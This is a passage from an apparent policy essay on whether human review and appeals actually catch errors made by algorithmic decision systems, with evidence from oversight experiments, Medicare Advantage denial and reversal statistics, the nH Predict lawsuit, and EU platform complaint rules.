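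A reviewer can only detect unfairness by some standard. Langer, Baum and Schlicker say that someone must choose that standard, and common definitions of fairness can't all hold at once. The agency might ask whether the system treats two people with the same income alike, or whether it is wrong as often about people born abroad as about people born in the country. It should write down its choice before the test so that it can't later pick the definition that makes its reviewers look best.

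### What experiments have found

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals counter a discriminatory system. The researchers first had 528 people do sums and decide how much of a loan to repay, then trained models to predict the results. A "generic" model used gender and nationality, and a "fair" one didn't. In 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair model and 477 had the generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on its model might lead them to discriminate.

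The professionals followed the generic model as much as the fair one. Without AI, they slightly favoured women. The fair model removed this preference, while the generic model led them to discriminate against women and Italians. They often overrode the AI, partly to suit their own preferences. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Their overrides did not remove the discrimination.

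The professionals earned more if the people they chose performed well, but nothing extra for fairness, so the results may reflect their incentives more than their ability to spot bias. Many real recruiters have similar incentives, though. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

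*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in performance using Hedges' g, which expresses a difference as a multiple of how much performance typically varies. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

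People and AI working together did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to distrust the AI.

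Most of these experiments predate current language models, but the pattern has held. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and combine 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). The combination did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. AI explanations were associated with larger gains for people, which the 2024 analysis had not found. The authors checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated work, and results vary widely between experiments. The collection includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many probably tested older models.

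Neither analysis measures how often people detect errors. In most of the decision tasks in the 2024 analysis, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, which is very different from checking one disputed entry against a bank statement. The results are a serious warning about reviewers who only redo the system's prediction, but they give much less reason for concern when a reviewer has her own evidence.

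Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, came closer to the test the agency needs. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10. The materials stated which of the five answers were correct, so any teacher could work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in another. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. When the mark was too harsh, the marks teachers gave were 22% further from the fair one if they had read that it came from an AI rather than a colleague. When it was too generous, the stated source made no clear difference.

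The 22% is a regression estimate, and the raw averages, 1.39 and 1.59 points from the fair mark, differ by only about 14%. Each teacher also marked just one exercise, for a small donation to charity. But the harsh mark resembles an adverse decision, and teachers were less willing to correct it when they thought it came from a machine. A test that mixed harsh and lenient errors could hide this reluctance, so the agency should report separately how often reviewers detect wrong suspensions.

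### Green's critique of oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other papers about government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some rely on officials' discretion to override the algorithm, and some demand "meaningful" oversight by people who understand the system and weigh all the relevant information. Drawing on research into how people use algorithms, Green concludes that people can't reliably do what these policies ask. Like Wachter and her co-authors, he warns that adding a token human can be enough to get around a ban on solely automated decisions. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. For example, police in London thought matches from a face recognition system were correct three times as often as they actually were. Training reduces automation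 bias but doesn't eliminate it.

Green argues that oversight rules therefore do harm of their own, by reassuring the public that a flawed system is safe to use and by moving the blame from the leaders who bought it to the staff who operate it. Detroit's police arrested a man because of a face recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the vendors bore more responsibility than the officers.

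Green finds a similar evasion in a Wisconsin case. The state's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the risk score COMPAS in sentencing if they also used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that the score is pointless unless it changes some sentences, so it needs to be good enough to do that.

His conclusion about what people can do is somewhat too broad. He didn't pool the results he cites, many of which concern people making predictions, and he mentions child welfare workers in Allegheny County who overrode many errors. The later finding that people improve results when they are better at the task than the AI also supports a narrower conclusion. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) accepts many of the criticisms but notes that operators have caught machines' errors, and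 examines what conditions make this possible. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for review by people who lack the means to do it, and recommends that organisations test whether reviewers have enough time, evidence, authority and protection.

Green himself would similarly require an agency to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and to win public approval, before it adopts an algorithm. EDPS (2025), a paper by the EU's data protection supervisor, also calls oversight effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". The remaining disagreement is about systems that Green thinks nobody should use, such as face recognition by police. Better error correction would make these systems harder to oppose, and measuring how often reviewers catch errors cannot settle whether they are legitimate.

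Testing does answer part of his worry about blame. An agency that has found that its officials catch only 42% of wrong suspensions can't credibly blame the next miss on one official's carelessness.

### What to do when review fails the test

The agency should begin by finding out why officials missed the other 116 inserted errors. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, list what a reviewer needs: the relevant information must be available, she must notice it and interpret it correctly, and she must be able to act. The recorded times and reasons might show this:

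| What went wrong | Missed errors | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The file lacked the payslips that showed the error | 60 | Better files |
| The official never opened the payslips | 30 | Fewer cases and more time |
| She read them but misapplied the rule | 16 | A clearer rule, and training |
| She saw the error but thought she couldn't reverse the decision | 10 | Written authority |

Improving the files is the obvious first step. If adding the missing payslips let officials catch half of those 60 errors, the detection rate would rise to 57%, and even the lower end of its interval would be well above break-even.

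More time per case should also help. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had an AI reviewer look for inserted errors in financial figures and limited how many figures it could check. The reviewer caught 32% of the errors with one check, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The study didn't test people, but human reviewers also can't find errors in documents they have no time to open. The agency could stop reviewing every suspension and give longer reviews to the cases with irregular incomes, where most of the errors are.

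Giving decision makers data on their own performance may also help, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends it. Practice alone is probably not enough. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

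The agency could reduce the number of errors reviewers have to catch by requiring a higher score before the system proposes a suspension. If the 1,000 lowest-scoring proposals included 300 of the wrong ones, dropping all 1,000 would prevent €600,000 of harm and cost €350,000 from losing the 700 correct suspensions. At these costs, unreviewed proposals in any score range do more harm than good if more than one in five is wrong.

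If a second official reread every suspension the first one upheld, and caught the same share of the findable errors, the two would together catch 59% of all errors, up from 42%. The combined rate would be 66% if the second official caught 42% of all the errors the first one missed, but neither can find the 60 errors whose payslips are missing from the file. False reversals would also nearly double, from 3% to 6%.

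Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose in *Beyond AI advice* that a person and the AI judge each case separately, with a second person deciding only if the two disagree. Using existing data on over 41,000 human decisions across ten sets of tasks, they calculated that this would be 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The second person would have to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

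But most of that gain came from cases where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than giving people advice, because people working alone tended to make the same mistakes as the AI. An agency could consider this method if it wants the most correct decisions overall, but should test it on inserted errors first if it uses review mainly to protect claimants from the system's errors.

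If none of this works, the agency has to ask whether it should use the system at all. ZEW (2023), a policy brief from a German economic research institute, argues that nobody should rely on human oversight that fails its tests. But officials alone may make more mistakes than the system, so the agency can use the blind judgements from the test to compare officials alone, the system alone, and the two together. If officials do best without the score, it should hide the score. If the system does best alone and its remaining errors are tolerable, the agency can drop prior review where the law allows and spend the money saved on fast appeals. If every arrangement leaves too many people wrongly without income, it should withdraw the system and keep paying benefits until it has a better way to decide.

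## Running appeals after a decision has taken effect

If a deployer lets decisions take effect without prior review, its appeals have to catch the errors. They can do so only if the affected people file them and someone then examines the case properly. An appeal has eight stages, and it can fail at any of them:

| Stage | What the deployer has to choose | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the right | Whether to send an appeal form with the decision or just mention the right | The person never learns that she can appeal |
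| Filing | The deadline, the channels, and how much proof to ask for at the start | The deployer demands full proof before it will open the case |
| Access to the file | Whether to send everything or hold back secrets | She argues against the wrong point |
| Pause | Whether the decision stays on hold meanwhile, and who pays if the appeal fails | She wins after the harm has happened |
| Fresh look | A colleague, a separate team or an outside body | The new reviewer repeats the old check on the old record |
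| Reasoned answer | A standard letter or a reply to her arguments | The letter repeats the original refusal |
| Remedy | Only reversing the decision, or also making good the loss | She gets the benefit back but not the flat she lost |
| Correction of the system | When one error should trigger a search for others | Only people who appealed get a correction |

The refused loan applicant's appeal could fail at the filing stage if the lender required a correction from the credit bureau before it would look at her bank statement. An employee from another team is independent enough to check that statement but would be a poor judge of whether the lender's cut-off is fair, so someone outside the lender should review the cut-off.

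Pausing a decision during an appeal matters most when the harm grows each day, as it does after a welfare payment stops. But if claimants who lose must repay all the money they received during the pause at once, some with valid cases will be afraid to appeal.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, calls for an impartial second look with published timelines and remedies that fix "both outcomes and rules". Robodebt had no remedy for the rule, since the tribunal's decisions helped only the people who had appealed. In a small US case that went better, an insurer refused a $108 claim because its software had picked the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapy provider. When inspectors from the US health department's watchdog asked about the claim, the insurer paid it and reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other requests (HHS Office of Inspector General, *Some Medicare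 Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, 2022).

### Denials and reversals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans, which are run by private insurers, require advance approval for many treatments. In 2024 the insurers decided 52.8 million requests and denied 4.1 million (7.7%) in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019. The insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered, or roughly 380,000. About 3.6 million denials were not appealed.

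For 2025, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a denial rate of 12% and a reversal rate of 67%. These newer figures don't show that appeals became harder to win, because they cover only the six largest insurers and non-urgent requests, and KFF weighted them by enrolment. Neither set of figures separates denials that involved AI from the rest.

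People disagree about why insurers reverse so many of their own denials. The obvious explanation is that the denials were wrong. According to *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026), the insurers' association AHIP replies that doctors' offices often supply documents on appeal that were missing from the original request. An insurer may also reverse a denial to avoid the risk of losing an outside review. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's public quality rating. In two other markets, which lack automatic outside review, KFF found lower reversal rates of 47% and 43%. Those markets differ in other ways, but the prospect of an outside review probably makes insurers more willing to reverse denials.

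Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher whom Connole interviewed, suggests requiring insurers to explain each reversal. This would cost insurers little, and the explanations would show whether an insurer should fix its reviews or ask for missing documents before it denies a request.

### What a reversal rate can show

Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials. Patients appeal 10,000 of them, and the insurer reverses 8,000 and upholds 2,000. If every appeal ruling is right, at least 8% of all denials were wrong. At most 98% were, because nobody has checked the other 90,000. In general:

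a × r ≤ w ≤ 1 − a × (1 − r)

- a is the share of denials that people appeal.
- r is the share of appeals that end in a reversal.
- w is the share of all denials that were wrong.

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so we can't assume that 80% of the unappealed denials were wrong too.

Figures on care after a hospital stay show how misleading the reversal rate can be. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests for skilled nursing facilities, which offer short-term nursing and therapy, at 19 insurers in June 2024. A companion report covered two more intensive kinds of care. The table converts the rates from both reports, which KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) brings together, into cases per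 1,000 requests:

| Type of care | Denied | Appealed | Reversed | Reversal rate | Possible share of wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 650 | 234 | 84 | 36% | 13–77% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 540 | 167 | 72 | 43% | 13–82% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 120 | 22 | 21 | 95% | 17–99% |

The inspectors were right to be alarmed by the 95% reversal rate. But for every 1,000 requests, insurers reversed four times as many denials of long-term hospital care, where the rate looks unremarkable.

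#### Checking denials that nobody appealed

An insurer can narrow the range by having independent doctors check a random sample of the unappealed denials. Suppose they check 400 and find that 40 (10%) were wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 7% to 13%, or 6,350 to 11,650 of the 90,000 unappealed denials. Adding the 8,000 reversals puts the share of all denials that were wrong at about 14% to 20%, instead of 8% to 98%. Even a sample of 100 with the same error rate would narrow it to about 12% to 22%.

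The best estimate would be 17,000 wrong denials, of which appeals corrected 8,000. The appeal process's detection rate would therefore be 47%, which is far more useful to know than its 80% reversal rate.

The inspector general's office did something similar for its 2022 report. Coding experts and doctors examined 247 denials of advance approval that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019, whether or not patients had appealed. They estimated that 13.3% of such denials were of requests that met Medicare's coverage rules, with an interval from 8.9% to 19.3%. The insurers had reversed only about a fifth of these within three months, or 2.8% of all denials. Both estimates come from a small sample, but they suggest that most denials of requests that met the rules were still in place after three months.

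The study also gives AHIP's argument some support. In 2019 Medicare Advantage insurers as a whole reversed at least 6% of their denials on appeal, about twice the 2.8%. The two groups of insurers aren't identical and the difference could partly be due to chance in the sample, but many of the reversed denials may have been defensible on the documents the insurer had at the time. If so, even the formula's lower limit overstates how many denials were wrong on the evidence then available. But the inspectors also found insurers demanding documents they already had. One denied a patient Botox for incontinence, saying it lacked information about earlier use, although the original request had included those records.

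### Allegations and findings about nH Predict

The best-known lawsuit over AI in health insurance concerns nH Predict, a tool that projects how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The tool belongs to naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary. Relatives of two deceased patients filed the suit in Minnesota in November 2023. ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth Faces Suit Over AI-Based Medicare Advantage Claim Denials* (2023) reports that one of the patients, Gene Lokken, broke his leg in May 2022 at age 91.

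The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement and cut off necessary care too early. UnitedHealth's health services division, Optum, replies that the tool only supports care planning and that qualified doctors decide on coverage. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news outlet STAT reported that internal documents set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected length. If that is accurate, a doctor's signature on a denial would be weak evidence that the doctor had made the decision. No court has yet ruled on whether the tool replaced doctors' judgement.

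*Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, by the American law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that the court dismissed some claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the plaintiffs pursue claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its policies that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. UnitedHealth would have broken that promise by letting the tool decide alone, even if the tool was accurate, so a trial could end without settling whether nH Predict is accurate.

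On 9 March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over many documents, some from as early as January 2017. They include analyses of nH Predict, records of staff performance reviews and pay, and the names of employees who took part in denying care to 300 patients. The judge cited a 2024 US Senate subcommittee report, which found that the insurer's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing is suspicious, but the company's policies and incentives may also have changed, so the judge considered the earlier records relevant.

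The case was still at this stage in the autumn. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota had reset the timetable for deciding whether other patients can join as a class (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). On 1 September the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs' experts until 14 October (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

Separately from the lawsuit, the inspector general found that naviHealth handled half of the nursing facility requests in the review and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers decided themselves and 9% at other contractors. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers reversed 97% of them. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing facility denials, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. These figures are strong grounds for examining how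 naviHealth reviews requests, but they don't show what part its software played.

The claim that nH Predict has "a 90% error rate" is much weaker. It was spreading again on social media in September 2026 (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). The complaint bases the figure on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, but also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those numbers, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

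### Who does not appeal

Yaver points out that people usually face an insurance appeal when they are already having a bad time. Older patients with cognitive decline may be unable to manage one, and the relatives who step in are often new to the system and dealing with a family crisis. In the inspector general's review, insurers denied 40% of nursing facility requests from people who already lived in a nursing home, compared with 11% for everyone else. Many of those residents are probably among the least able to appeal.

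Waiting also costs money. According to KFF, an initial denial of care after a hospital stay delayed that care by five to six days on average, and many patients pay a daily charge while they remain in hospital. Some will go home or pay for the care themselves rather than wait. People may also think a small loss isn't worth appealing. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome who had received a cane within the past five years. The inspectors' doctors found that the patient needed the walker, but many people would buy one or go without rather than appeal.

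Appeal rates also differ between organisations. In 2024, people appealed 19.9% of denials at CVS and 1.6% at Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group. Kaiser's doctors may settle disputes before a formal appeal or be reluctant to appeal against their own organisation. The figures are consistent with both explanations.

A deployer can make appealing easier by accepting appeals by phone, letting a doctor or adviser file them, and asking for proof only later. It can also start a review itself when a denial affects someone who is unlikely to appeal. The sample of unappealed denials can show which groups are not appealing wrong decisions. If 5% of the sampled denials were wrong overall but 20% were wrong among people over 85, the deployer should review that group's denials without waiting for anyone to object.

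Pausing a decision during an appeal would help people who cannot wait for the result. When insurers reverse 95% of appealed nursing facility denials, a pause would mostly make them pay earlier for care they would have covered anyway. Pauses might lead more people with weak cases to appeal, so an insurer could start with urgent cases.

### Complaints about online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users two ways to challenge a platform's decision without going to court. One is the complaint system in Article 20, which requires all but the smallest platforms to accept complaints electronically and free of charge for at least six months after the decision. Users can complain about removed or demoted posts, suspended accounts and lost payments, and people who reported a post can complain if the platform left it up. The platform must give reasons for its answer. Qualified staff must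 supervise the process, so the platform can't decide complaints by automated means alone.

Under Article 21, users can take the dispute to an independent settlement body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. It charges the user little or nothing, and if the user wins, the platform pays the fees. The platform must engage in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the decision.

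Suppose a platform mistakes a knife maker's post for a weapon sale and suspends her for two weeks. Her complaint will help only if the reviewer sees her photo of the chef's knife, which the system never received. If the platform rejects the complaint, she can go to a settlement body, but it can take up to three months to decide, so the suspension may end first. A ruling in her favor could still clear her record, so that the platform's next mistake doesn't count as a repeat violation.

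She also has to file the second challenge herself, whereas a Medicare Advantage plan must forward a denial it upholds. Platforms could offer a one-click option to forward the file to a settlement body. That would bring in people who give up after the first rejection, though the platforms would also pay more fees.

The act requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive, how many decisions they reverse, and the outcomes of disputes before settlement bodies. These figures have the same limits as the insurers' figures. Someone who loses a 20-year-old account will fight much harder than someone who loses a comment, so reversal rates mostly reflect the cases people care about. Settlement bodies should also keep a separate count of cases they decide for the user because the platform failed to supply the content. Such a ruling is fair to the user, but it isn't evidence that the post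 followed the rules.

Abiri doubts that procedures like these can fully justify platforms' power. He argues that internal appeals and court-like boards can make a company's decisions less arbitrary, but don't justify letting a company make the rules for public debate. Even if he is right, users still need a quick way to recover their accounts.

### When explanations reduce appeals

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some learned how the AI worked, others learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports the results on seven-point scales. Confidence in the reliability of the process was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal was 5.26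 without an explanation, 4.46 among people told how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation.

The researchers see this as a way to strengthen trust in courts, but it might equally talk people out of justified appeals. The reported results don't compare right rulings with wrong ones, so they can't show whether the added trust was deserved. The participants were also imagining the case, so unlike the loan applicant, who knows that she paid, they had no facts of their own to check the explanation against.

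Another reason for caution is that feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Courts should treat people with respect, but a polite letter that explains nothing might have much the same effect. Even with an explanation, the average intention to appeal stayed above the scale's midpoint, so people had not simply resigned themselves to the ruling.

A fall in appeals can be good or bad, depending on who stops appealing. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and half of each group appeals. An explanation that reassures everyone equally might lower both appeal rates to 40%. Total appeals would fall from 500 to 400, but ten fewer wrongly refused people would appeal. An explanation that lists the facts the lender used might instead lower the rate to 20% among the rightly refused and raise it to 80% among the wrongly refused. Total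 appeals would then fall to 260, while 30 more wrongly refused people would appeal. A manager who counted only total appeals would prefer the second explanation just because its total was lower, and might mistake the first for a success.

Researchers could test this by giving half the participants a ruling with an error they can detect from facts they already know. A good explanation should make people less likely to appeal a correct ruling and more likely to appeal a wrong one. A deployer can use its sample of unappealed decisions to compare the appeal rates for correct and wrong rulings.

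### AI tools that write or decide appeals

Language models make appeals much easier to write, as the rise in complaints to Ireland's data protection regulator suggests. A tool with access to the file could also compare the stated reason for the decision with the evidence. In the Botox case, it could have pointed to the records that the insurer said were missing. But the tool may invent a medical fact or a legal rule, so the person appealing or an adviser should check each statement before filing.

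Easier filing can also lower the reversal rate while correcting more wrong denials. Suppose appeals against the 100,000 denials rise from 10,000 to 30,000, and the insurer reverses 12,000 instead of 8,000. Then 4,000 more patients get their care, even though the reversal rate falls from 80% to 40%. The lower rate might look like evidence that people are filing too many weak appeals. Because the insurer has checked more denials, the possible range for the share that were wrong also narrows, to between 12% and 82%.

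An organisation that receives three times as many appeals will want AI to help decide them. Caputo expects government agencies to use AI to process masses of claims, and courts and the public to use it to question large records and find the assumptions behind a decision. He proposes that courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI tools against set standards. For appeals, the audit should include deliberately inserted errors, because a tool that agrees with the original system may be repeating its mistakes.

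A sensible division of work is to let AI grant appeals and leave rejections to people. If an insurer denied a request only because a test result was missing, software can approve it as soon as the result arrives, without a person having to agree. If the software can't approve the appeal, a person should read the patient's arguments and the evidence, since a second automated refusal would give her little reason to think anyone had listened. The insurer would still need to check a sample of the automatic approvals for fraud and mistakes.

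### Reaching a human in customer service

Some people can't even begin an appeal. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) describes the case of Amy Pollick, who lost $125 when hackers emptied her PayPal account in the summer of 2026. She turned to the company's chatbot, which offered to connect her to a human. She typed "Yes" four times, and each time it repeated the offer.

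New American laws would not have helped her. Georgia and Utah passed laws on AI in health insurance in 2026, and from 2027 Georgia will require a human to review and approve every adverse decision on advance approval. Colorado's right to human review covers only decisions in fields such as credit, work and housing. In August 2024 the White House promised a federal rule that would let customers reach a person by pressing one button, but the CFPB, which was supposed to write it, never proposed one.

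Elliott wants every customer to have the right to talk to a person. Companies' objection that staff are expensive and chatbots can handle most questions is fair for opening hours or delivery dates, but much weaker when a customer reports a theft or disputes a decision. Reaching a person helps only if that person can open a case, stop further losses or approve a refund. A company could also treat each failed handover as a complaint filed at that moment, so that the deadline for an answer starts while the customer is still stuck with the chatbot.
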